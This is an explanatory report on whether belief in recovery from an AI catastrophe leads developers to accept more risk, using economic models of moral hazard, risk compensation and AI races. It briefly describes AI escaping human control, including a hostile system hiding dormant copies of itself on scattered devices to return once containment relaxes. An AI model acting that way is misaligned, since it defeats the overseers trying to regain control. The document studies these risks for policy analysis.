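# Does expecting to recover from a catastrophe make developers of advanced AI take more risk?

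## What recoverability means and how it could change the risks people take

Companies that build advanced AI decide how much danger to accept each time they release a new system. Suppose two companies each put the chance that their next system escapes human control at 1 percent, and both would earn the same profit from releasing it. Staff at the first company expect that if the system escaped, governments would shut down data centres, regain control after enormous losses and rebuild over a decade. Staff at the second expect that nobody would ever regain control. The first company has less reason to delay its release. Whether developers and governments behave this way is an open empirical question, but if they do, preparing to survive an AI disaster could make one more likely.

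The 2026 International AI Safety Report draws the same contrast when it defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its emergency planning scheme on that distinction. If people can regain control, they need plans to contain the system, eliminate the threat and recover. If they cannot, only work done beforehand helps. Engineers may be able to make some unrecoverable scenarios recoverable, for instance by giving people physical controls that shut down energy infrastructure quickly.

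### What people could recover, and what they expect to

A catastrophe is an event that causes death or ruin on a national or global scale, whether or not humanity later recovers. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers, because it goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. Humanity might or might not recover from a civilizational collapse, which the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *civilizational collapse* defines as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world for an extended period. The philosopher Toby Ord counts collapse as existential only when it is unrecoverable.

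Recoverability is how much of what a catastrophe destroys people can regain, how likely they are to regain it, and how soon. These can vary separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes recovering by a given date from avoiding a permanent end. A society still in ruins after fifty years has missed a fifty-year deadline but may still recover later. Resilience is the capacity to withstand a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards.

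Recoverability affects a decision only through what the decision maker believes about it, and that belief may be wrong. *Civilisation resilience*, a page by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers some grounds for optimism. It says that survivors of a nuclear winter could probably eat algae and that a population far smaller than today's could sustain itself, but it warns that very little research supports these judgements. *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction. *No Place to Hide?* compared places on Earth for their resilience to seven kinds of disaster, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and pandemics, and found none resilient to all seven. Even Australia, which did best, would need trade and cooperation with other countries.

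A takeover by AI is not among the seven, and it may differ from all of them because the AI could deliberately obstruct recovery. Gruetzemacher notes that a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and return once people relax their containment measures. A developer whose confidence in recovery comes from thinking about wars and plagues may therefore be overconfident.

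Recovery can also be possible for the decision maker but not for most of the people at risk. An executive with a stocked shelter in a remote country may expect to survive a collapse that kills millions of others.

### Making a disaster less likely and making it less bad

The expected loss from a disaster is its probability, p, multiplied by the loss if it happens, L. Testing and slower development lower p, while food reserves and hardened power grids lower L. Economists call the first kind of effort self-protection and the second self-insurance, following a 1972 paper by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker.

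Measures that lower p and measures that lower L change incentives differently. Cutting p by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × L, so if a decision maker comes to believe that survivors would regain half of L, prevention becomes worth half as much. A measure that lowers p doesn't change the value of lowering it by another point. People may still respond to such a measure by going faster, because each increase in speed now adds less danger. Writers on resilience often cite evidence of this response, even though it works through a different mechanism. For example, a study of drivers with better brakes, which make a crash less likely, is weak evidence about drivers who expect to survive a crash without serious injury.

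Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance replaces people's own efforts to shrink a loss, but that efforts to make the loss less likely may rise with insurance, as Courbage (2001) explains in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*. Cushioning a loss therefore need not weaken prevention. However, this result depends on a premium that falls as the insured person becomes safer, and AI developers pay no premium for humanity's capacity to rebuild. Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2016) describe their laboratory experiment as the first to test whether insurance and loss-reducing effort replace each other.

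Some models of AI risk leave out L. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which asks how fast to develop AI, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, which rules out recovery. It measures danger by a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11 percent. Such a model can show how p changes with pacing, which means holding AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match, but not what effect a belief in recovery has.

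Riskier behaviour could cancel some of the benefit of resilience work. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is the chance of a catastrophe times the chance that it proves permanent. (This leaves out permanent losses that arrive without a catastrophe, for example through a gradual loss of human influence.) If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and half of catastrophes are permanent, the existential risk is 5 percent. If resilience work then cuts the permanent share to a quarter and nobody changes their behaviour, the risk falls to 2.5 percent. But if developers feel safer and speed up until the chance of catastrophe reaches 15 percent, the existential risk is 3.75 percent, and half the benefit is lost.

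That lost share is the offset, here 50 percent. If the chance of catastrophe had risen to 20 percent, the offset would have been 100 percent, and above that the resilience work would have increased existential risk. With an offset of 50 percent, existential risk has fallen, but the chance of catastrophe has risen by half. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival would call this a success, but the people who die in the additional catastrophes are worse off.

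### Moral hazard, risk compensation and crowding out

The term "moral hazard" comes from nineteenth-century insurance. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, quote a writer who complained in 1885 that it "involves rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". Some insurers used it to mean arson for the insurance money, others mere carelessness. Economists later narrowed it to changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer does not detect, as when an owner skips an expensive fire-protection system because the building is insured. Hale (2005), in *Moral Hazards*, discusses a public version of the problem, which critics raised after Hurricane Katrina when they argued that levees and federal rescue had encouraged people to settle on land that floods. Hale also argues that, despite the name, responding to such incentives is not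 inherently immoral.

Moral hazard arises when someone else bears part of the loss. Risk compensation can occur even when the person taking the risk would bear the whole loss, because an activity has become safer or its accidents milder. Hedlund's survey of the subject, *Risky business* (2000), describes people who "use up" added safety through riskier actions. In *Green Moral Hazards*, Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) distinguish the two by who makes the decisions. A government that provides health insurance shields people from the results of their own choices, whereas someone who uses a condom and then has riskier sex has made both decisions alone. Many writers don't make this distinction. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, for example, gives moral hazard as another name for risk compensation.

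For AI, the distinction between moral hazard and risk compensation matters because it affects the remedy. A company that counts on taxpayers to cover the damage has a moral hazard problem, and making it liable would help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence that the United States government's backstop for terrorism insurance, created after the attacks of September 2001, generated moral hazard. If a company's leaders would suffer along with everyone else but sincerely expect humanity to rebuild, the extra risk they take is risk compensation. Liability would help much less in that case, because the leaders already count the loss as their own and just expect it to be smaller.

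Risk compensation is also a weaker claim than risk homeostasis, a theory often discussed with it, because compensation can be partial. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* explains that, under risk homeostasis, people try to keep the danger they perceive at a preferred level, so they respond to any perceived gain in safety by taking enough new risk to cancel it.

Crowding out is another distinct response. A developer may do less safety work of its own if outsiders do some. For example, suppose a laboratory shrinks its containment team because the government has hardened the power grid. This is crowding out even if the laboratory doesn't build anything faster.

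### Four conditions

For belief in recovery to make AI developers take more risk, four things must hold:

1. The developer believes that recovery is likely.
2. The belief lowers the loss that the developer expects to bear.
3. Fear of that loss was holding the developer back.
4. The developer is free to go faster.

People must be aware of a safeguard before they can expect it to help them recover. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* observes that better brakes encourage drivers to go faster but shatterproof windscreens do not, because drivers do not notice the windscreen. By the same reasoning, a grain reserve cannot change an AI executive's plans if no AI executive has heard of it.

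Belief in recovery reduces the expected loss more for some people than for others, depending on what they value. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of people and one that kills everyone. Among those who ranked the outcomes in that order, only 23 percent thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was worse than the step from none to 80. The share rose to 50 percent when participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they were told the future would be wonderful if humanity survived. Most people seem to judge a catastrophe mainly by its deaths, which recovery doesn't undo, so expecting civilization to rebuild should reassure them little. It should reassure people who care a great deal about the distant future much more,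 and Schubert and colleagues found that people working to reduce existential risk consistently saw extinction as uniquely bad. However, the survey measured moral judgements, and participants did not have to choose how much risk to take. A purely selfish developer might value a private shelter highly but hardly care whether humanity recovered a century later.

The condition about fear is about restraint, the gap between what an actor does and what it would do if it weren't worried about danger. A company that already builds as fast as its chips, money and staff allow is not holding back, so good news about recovery cannot speed it up. Restraint may grow as systems become more dangerous, and the possible offset would then grow too.

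In *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, Bjoernskau holds that drivers need both a motive to adapt and some way of doing so. Hedlund expects drivers to compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, feel its effect, have a motive to change their behavior and are free to do so. Law or a shortage of computing power could deny AI developers that freedom, whatever they believe about recovery.

### Rival hypotheses

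The simplest competing view is that belief in recovery has no effect worth worrying about. Some health researchers take this view of risk compensation in general. *Give PrEP a chance*, about drugs that protect people from HIV, argues for moving on from the concept. It says the economist Sam Peltzman was wrong to conclude, in a famous 1975 study, that American car-safety standards had not reduced road deaths. The failure of one founding study does not show that the effect is zero everywhere, but it does mean that nobody can assume the effect exists.

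Preparation might also make people more careful. Building a sea wall could make residents less worried about carbon emissions. But as Jebari and colleagues point out, it could also make climate change feel more real to them and prompt them to cut their emissions. Wagner and Zizzamia call this second response an inverse moral hazard. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe a possible case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people who chose to wear masks outdoors without being required to also kept further away from others. The researchers attribute this to the wearers' sense of having chosen freely. However, cautious people may do both, so the pattern does not prove that masks made anyone more careful.

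Belief in recovery can also encourage caution more directly. Stopping a runaway AI system might require shutting down power or communications across a country. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order the shutdown if they expect their society to survive it.

A third possibility is that the belief is an excuse. A developer might decide to press ahead for money, rivalry or conviction, and only afterwards start saying that humanity would recover. Optimism about recovery and risk-taking would still go together, as the main hypothesis predicts, but changing the developer's mind about recovery would not change the risks it takes. To tell this explanation from the main hypothesis, researchers need to see the belief change first, for some outside reason, and then check whether the developer's risk-taking changes too.

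### Where the evidence comes from

The question of whether expecting to recover makes people take more risk is much older than AI. The best measurements come from insurance and road safety, because claims and crashes are common enough to count, but the losses are small and society stays intact. Experiments can establish cause by changing one belief at a time, but the stakes are usually modest. Formal models show what would follow if decision makers had certain aims and beliefs, but not whether real decision makers have them.

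Nuclear civil defence, the effort to protect a population in a nuclear war, is the closest case in scale. Governments weighed the risk of catastrophe while planning to survive it. But there is only one history to study, and many other things changed along with beliefs about survival, so the effect of those beliefs is hard to isolate. In the debate over solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, critics fear that having a technical fallback will weaken efforts at prevention. Jebari and colleagues reply that governments can pair the fallback with other policies that keep up the pressure to prevent, and that describing the two as a trade-off may itself lead people to see prevention as optional.

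The argument matters in practice for AI because advocates present resilience as the easier course. Gruetzemacher calls it politically tractable in a way that slowing development is not. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, uses the term "response risk" for the danger that such research recommends measures that do net harm. Resilience would do net harm only if the offset exceeded 100 percent. AI developers' statements can show whether they believe in recovery, but showing that this belief led them to take more risk requires evidence of what they did and when.

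## What theory predicts for a single decision maker

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of a company that builds AI, to study whether outsiders who make AI safer might lead the company to build something more dangerous. He did not discuss recovery from a catastrophe, but his model includes a term for how bad the catastrophe would be, so it can also show what a company does when it expects a milder one. The model has only one company. Competition changes the answer, but leaving it out makes the effect of the company's own fears easier to see.

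### Trammell's model

The company chooses C, which measures how capable its AI system is and how widely it releases the system. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work. After release, the system either causes a catastrophe immediately or proves safe. The probability that it proves safe is

P = e^(−C/S)

When C is 0, P is 1, so C = 0 stands for the most capable system that carries no risk. As C rises, P falls towards 0, and it falls more slowly when S is large.

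Trammell measures capability by what it is worth to the company, so each unit of C adds one unit of benefit. The company also has something to lose. The constant k is how much worse the catastrophe is than life without the technology. If the catastrophe counts as 0, then life without the technology is worth k, and life with a system that proves safe is worth C + k. The company's expected payoff is therefore

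P(C + k) = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the prize by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of winning it by a proportion 1/S. The company keeps raising C until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its best choice is

C = S − k

If k is larger than S, even the first step isn't worth the danger and the company stays at C = 0.

Suppose k = 5. When S = 5, the company takes no risk. If outsiders double S to 10, the company chooses C = 5, and the chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.61. If they double S again to 20, it chooses C = 15, and the chance of survival falls to 0.47. In this model, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely whenever k is above zero and the company is already taking some risk. Trammell gives aviation as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there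 would be fewer crashes than there are today.

### When the catastrophe becomes less bad

Greater recoverability can be modeled as a fall in k, though Trammell does not take this step. If survivors could rebuild most of what they lost, the gap between the catastrophe and ordinary life would be narrower, but any given system would be just as likely to cause a catastrophe. Because people may survive a catastrophe, P now stands for the chance of avoiding one.

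The table shows what happens with S = 10 as k falls from 10 to 0. The last column is the company's expected benefit minus its expected loss, compared with staying at C = 0.

| Loss in a catastrophe (k) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of no catastrophe (P) | Expected loss, (1 − P)k | Company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.82 | 1.45 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.61 | 1.97 | 1.07 |
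| 2 | 8 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 2.49 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.37 | 0 | 3.68 |

Capability (C) and the loss from a catastrophe (k) always add up to 10, so the company adds one unit of capability for every unit of loss that recovery removes. Catastrophes therefore become steadily more likely as they become less severe. As k falls from 10 to 0, the expected loss rises from zero and then returns to zero. At k = 10 the potential loss deters the company from taking any risk, and at k = 0 catastrophes are common but do no harm. The expected loss is highest when recovery is partial, peaking at about 2.0 when k is near 5.6.

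The offset, or the share of the benefit lost, depends on how far k falls. If k drops from 8 to 5 and the company doesn't react, the expected loss falls from 1.45 to 0.91. Because the company does react, the expected loss rises to 1.97, an offset of about 195 percent. If k drops from 8 to 2, the offset is about 68 percent, so the expected loss still falls, though by much less than if the company had stayed at C = 2.

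These figures depend on the formula for P, which Trammell chose because it is easy to work with. In a discussion of the model he also tried P = 1 − C²/S, in which the first small steps in capability are almost harmless. With S = 10, the expected loss still rises and then falls as k decreases, from 0.26 at k = 8 to a peak of about 0.35 near k = 3, and then to zero at k = 0. But k has to fall below about 1.2 before recoverability brings the expected loss below its level at k = 8, compared with about 2.8 under the first formula.

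### Who gains and who loses

The company gains every time k falls, as the last column of the table shows. It could keep its old level of capability and lose less in a catastrophe, so if it chooses a riskier level, it must expect to gain even more.

Other people get no such guarantee. Suppose the public suffers the same loss k in a catastrophe but receives none of the benefit. Its expected loss is then higher at every intermediate value of k than at k = 10, where the company took no risk. If the public starts at k = 8 instead, better recoverability hurts it until k falls below about 2.8.

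If the public instead receives benefits worth half as much as the company's, it expects a net loss of 0.63 at k = 8 and 0.45 at k = 5, but a net gain of 0.70 at k = 2. People who share in the proceeds of AI could reasonably welcome better recovery plans even if those plans lead to more catastrophes, and people who receive little or nothing, perhaps because they live in poorer countries, could reasonably object.

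### Mistaken beliefs about recovery

So far the company has been right about k. Now suppose that the true loss is 8 but the company believes it is 4. It chooses C = 6 instead of C = 2, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 0.82 to 0.55, and the expected loss rises from 1.45 to 3.6. The mistake also hurts the company, because its expected benefit is only 3.3, less than the expected loss. It would have done better to take no risk at all.

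The opposite mistake, overestimating the loss, protects the public. If the true loss is 4 but the company believes it is 8, the expected loss is 0.73, compared with 1.80 if the company judges the loss correctly.

The same calculation applies to private recoverability. An executive with a well-stocked shelter may correctly expect to lose 4 in a catastrophe in which everyone else loses 8. That executive also chooses C = 6 and imposes the same expected loss of 3.6 on each of the others. Better information would not change this choice, because the executive's expectation is already correct.

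Trammell considered errors about the probability of a catastrophe rather than its size. In one of his examples, the company believes its systems are as safe as they would be with twice as much safety work. With S = 10 and k = 8, it chooses C = 12, and the expected loss is 5.6. In this model, overestimating safety work by a factor of two does more harm than underestimating the damage by a factor of two.

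One reader told Trammell that AI companies and safety researchers seem to disagree mainly about how large the danger is, not about what they want. Trammell agreed that this might be the more important difference, but thought their preferences also differed. The distinction matters because evidence about how hard recovery would be could sway a company that has misjudged k, but not one that knows k and cares less about it.

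### Companies that are not holding back

Trammell's basic model lets C rise without limit. In practice, larger systems cost more to build and run, so a company would stop building larger ones at some point even if there were no risk. Trammell represents this limit with a ceiling on C.

Suppose C has a ceiling of 2. With S = 10 and k = 8, the company is already at the ceiling. If recoverability lowers k to 5, the company still chooses C = 2, and the expected loss falls from 1.45 to 0.91. At k = 2, the expected loss is 0.36. The company offsets none of this benefit because it cannot raise C. With a ceiling of 4, the company raises C as k falls until k reaches 6, after which further recoverability lowers the expected loss with no offset.

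Trammell thinks a hard ceiling exaggerates the contrast, because most people who use a dangerous technology are held back by its dangers at least slightly. If aeroplanes became 1 percent safer, he would expect people to fly slightly more or take slightly less care, but by less than 1 percent. He also expects people to take time to respond to a safer technology, and risk is lower in the meantime. He thinks risk compensation is usually partial, since efforts to make things safer usually seem to work when researchers measure their effects.

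A reader objected that the model may not apply to AI, because fear does not restrain AI developers much. They might continue at full speed until they either succeed or cause a disaster, in which case they would not offset the benefit of safety work by taking more risk. The reader thought everyone might realistically become more cautious later, and that earlier safety research could then weaken that caution. But much of this research also helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer continues alone.

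Trammell accepted that developers showed little restraint in 2024 and said he did not know enough about AI to judge how large the effect was. He thought restraint had a good chance of growing. Developers may hold back much more if they come to believe that a system could bring enormous benefits but might also destroy everything. So a developer's lack of response to recoverability today is weak evidence about how it would respond later, when its systems are more dangerous.

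### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

In Trammell's model the company decides once and learns the result immediately, but real developers can wait and learn more before they commit. Waiting is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent, so developers who believe mistakes are reversible have a second reason to go faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose many sectors can each switch to a new technology, such as generative AI. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster strikes, each sector that is using the technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back. A planner who wants the best result for society adopts the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds

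μ × λ × η × (the damage and lost output from being stuck with it)

Here μ is the probability the planner currently assigns to the technology being disastrous, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so the planner extends the technology to more sectors. Since η multiplies the whole expected loss, a lower η leads to earlier adoption.

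In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, η is 0.5, and the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the planner takes about 40 years to adopt it everywhere. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth delays adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power, and a short delay gives up little when the benefits stretch far into the future.

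Acemoglu and Lensman do not report the effect of changing η, but it can be calculated from their formula. In the slower-growth case, lowering η from 0.5 to 0.25 brings the first adoption forward from about year 18 to about year 12, and full adoption from about year 43 to about year 34. If the disaster strikes between roughly year 12 and year 35, more sectors are stuck on average than with the higher η, because more are using the technology. If it strikes later, fewer are stuck. Similarly, in Trammell's model, a moderate improvement in recoverability increased the expected loss until the company reached its ceiling. The equivalent ceiling here is adoption by every sector.

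There are two important differences, though. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption makes the disaster more damaging but not more likely. And the planner counts everyone's losses, so the extra exposure is worth it for society as a whole. Private firms may count only part of the damage. In one example, firms count only the square root of the damage, and they finish adopting the technology in about year 30 instead of year 43.

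η is also easy to overinterpret, because switching back stops further damage but doesn't undo the damage already done. For example, a hospital system that can return to its old software after an AI disaster may prevent further deaths, but it can't bring back the patients who have already died.

Developers can also learn by building. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, in which a company discovers a technology's dangers by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, in which the dangers become clearer over time. In their model, a company can never scale back down, so a company that moves slowly can still stop at a low level if it later learns of serious dangers. If companies could scale back down freely, they wouldn't need to go slowly to keep that option, and learning by doing would be more attractive.

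Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn more. They prove that it gives the best guaranteed result for society across a wide range of companies, including those that would suffer less than everyone else if the technology proved harmful. A regulator could therefore set the limit without knowing which executives have shelters. But the proof assumes that companies reason correctly from what they know, so it doesn't cover a company that is wrong about recovery.

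### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to AI far more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching such a system to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

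(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true whenever x is below 97 percent.

Bostrom assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone immediately, which rules out recovery. Suppose instead that half of humanity would survive and live out an ordinary 40 years, so that the average person could expect 20 years after a catastrophe. If superintelligence would extend life expectancy to 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. The increase is small because the prospect of 1,400 years already makes almost any risk acceptable in this model. If superintelligence would extend life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, a case Bostrom also considers, the highest acceptable risk rises from 33 to 50 percent. Belief in recovery therefore raises the acceptable risk more for someone who expects modest benefits from AI than for someone who expects enormous ones.

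The answer also depends on whether the survivors could try again. If they could, and eventually reached 1,400 years, the average person could expect about 700 years even after a catastrophe. Launching would then be better than never launching, whatever the risk. A developer who expects a second chance would have far less reason for caution than one who expects only that some people will survive.

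Developers can also delay the launch while they make the system safer, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic model recommends waiting 8.1 months. If half of humanity would survive the catastrophe, the wait shortens to about 6.5 months. Other assumptions matter more. For example, when Bostrom values each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the recommended wait for the same initial risk grows to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of extra life count for less.

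Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before launching it. Safety tests during the pause can increase the risk people end up taking. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are still better off on average, because they can launch sooner when the results are good.

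In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the position in Bostrom's paper as accelerationism and says he finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says that a full judgement would have to include other factors. In an earlier timing model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) did consider what is best for humanity. He found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

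### How much worse is extinction?

The value of k depends on what the decision maker cares about. For longtermists, who think that what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the distant future, k depends mainly on whether humanity recovers.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for this view. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone (recounted in Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*). Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 percent might rebuild and their descendants might flourish for a very long time. Few participants in Schubert and colleagues' survey shared his judgment unprompted.

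Bostrom's *Existential Risks* calls disasters that humanity could recover from "endurable". Its examples include a conventional world war and a Nazi-style regime that lasts for a decade. It adds that a risk can be endurable without being acceptable. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* nevertheless defends a rule called maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An OK outcome can therefore include a recoverable disaster that kills billions.

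Someone who ranks disasters this way may respond very strongly to small changes in the estimated chance of recovery. Suppose that extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 in Trammell's model and a recoverable catastrophe as a loss of almost nothing. With S = 10, a company that thinks 99 percent of catastrophes are recoverable has k = 10 and takes no risk. A company that thinks 99.5 percent are recoverable has k = 5 and accepts a 39 percent chance of a catastrophe. Nobody can estimate recoverability to within half a percentage point, so two equally sincere longtermists could easily differ this much in the risk they accept. The second company accepts only about a 0.2 percent chance of extinction, because almost all of the catastrophes it risks are recoverable ones, which it counts as almost no loss.

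This ranking depends on humanity having a long expected future. If humanity faced an unavoidable 20 percent chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last only about five centuries. Extinction would still be worse than a disaster that killed 99 percent of people, but a longtermist would have much less reason to treat that disaster as almost negligible by comparison.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, disputes the assumption that all futures that aren't nearly worthless are about equally good. They imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but would also make the future permanently more authoritarian and 5 percent less valuable. Following maxipok would mean creating this government, even though the world would lose about four percentage points of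 expected value.

MacAskill and Assadi's argument applies to recovery because survivors could rebuild their cities and population but with worse institutions or values, and never regain what they had. If a catastrophe caused even a 5 percent permanent loss, k would be at least 50 on the scale where extinction counts as 1,000. That is five times the loss that makes the company take no risk in the example above. Longtermists who take this possibility seriously therefore have strong reasons to fear catastrophes that most people would call recoverable.

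Defenders of maxipok can reply that it is only a rule of thumb. In a discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same argument, one commenter agreed that the strong version of the rule is false but thought the rule could still be useful. The commenter worried that confusing the strong version with the rule of thumb would make the weaker version harder to discuss. But a developer who uses maxipok even as a rule of thumb needs some other reason to avoid disasters that humanity would survive.

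Some critics think the categories draw attention away from such disasters. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes research on existential risk for largely ignoring the extensive scholarship on genocide and its prevention, and partly blames Bostrom's narrow terminology.

Most people do not seem to give very large disasters extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed surveys that asked people to choose between risks with the same expected number of deaths. For example, a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die has the same expected toll as the certain death of 200. In 13 of the 19 results they list, people preferred to risk the larger disaster. Three results show the opposite and three are mixed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, by contrast, argues that governments should give priority to the one-in-a-million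 risk, because losing most of a country's population is more than a million times worse than losing 200 people.

If perceived harm grows more slowly than the number of deaths, halving the deaths removes less than half of the perceived harm. Expecting a milder catastrophe would then reduce people's caution less than if they weighed every death equally. But the surveys are weak evidence about decisions on AI, because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths.

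## What theory predicts when developers or states race

A company with no rivals can escape a danger by holding back, but a company in a race may face it anyway, because a rival could release a similar system a few months later. Researchers have modelled such races since at least 2013, with different results for how racers would respond if a disaster were milder. In several models the racers take more risk, as Trammell's lone company did, and in one they don't react at all. Their response depends a lot on whether a racer that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too.

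### Fear of losing and fear of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that much later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

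A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's system works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the teams settle on

s = μ / (e × n)

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

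The model has no separate variable for the severity of a disaster, because it always scores a disaster as 0 and success as 1. But severity affects e, the cost of losing to a rival divided by the cost of a disaster, with both costs measured against success. A milder disaster therefore raises e. Suppose losing costs 40 and a disaster costs 100, so e is 0.4. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 37.5 percent. If the teams come to expect recovery to reduce the cost of a disaster to 80, the chance rises to 50 percent and the expected loss rises from 37.5 to 40. If they expect recovery to reduce the cost to 50, the chance rises to 69 percent but the expected loss falls to 34. The expected loss also rose and then fell in Trammell's model.

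*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing for a military technology. Each state's knowledge grows randomly over time. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that masters the technology can deploy it without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1, so e is again the harm from losing divided by the harm from a disaster. In the least dangerous equilibrium, a rise in e never lowers the chance of disaster and often raises it.

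Their condition for two equally advanced states to wait until one of them masters the technology is simple. Both wait if

e × (chance that an early attempt ends the race) ≤ 2 × (chance that it causes a disaster)

The 2 appears because a state that waits still has an even chance of winning. Suppose an early attempt with the weaker version has a 12.5 percent chance of ending the race and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The states then wait if a disaster would be at least 6.25 times as bad as losing. If they come to believe it would be only four times as bad, at least one of them gains by deploying early.

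A milder disaster can also change which state is more dangerous. A state that has fallen behind usually waits when e is low, but it gambles when e is high and its weaker technology still has a reasonable chance of winning. The leader may then take more risk to finish first. Stafford and colleagues assume throughout that a disaster is worse than losing, so their results don't cover a government that would rather rebuild after a shared disaster than live under its rival.

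### Safety gains that racers spend on speed

The best-known warning drawn from these models is about safer technology, not milder disasters. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web tool for exploring AI races, describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe in which a breakthrough makes every system safer at a given level of performance. Companies may respond by building more powerful systems until the danger is as great as before. The exception is a company that already builds the most powerful system it can, as with the ceiling in Trammell's model.

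Stafford and colleagues find that a small safety improvement can raise the total danger, because it can lead a state to deploy a technology it would otherwise not have deployed. Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome plausible in a model but very unlikely in practice, since it requires restrictive assumptions about how safety improves and what determines who wins the race. Both findings concern the probability of disaster, not the response to better prospects of recovery.

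A related model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) is more useful here because it gives each player its own disaster cost, d. The prize for winning is worth 1, and a disaster destroys it. In the basic version, a player's gain from avoiding a disaster is therefore its chance of winning plus d. In an even race between two players with d = 1, that gain is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If one player comes to expect that it would recover completely from everything except the loss of the prize, its d falls to 0 and its gain from avoiding a disaster falls to 0.5, which leaves it with a third of its original motive for safety.

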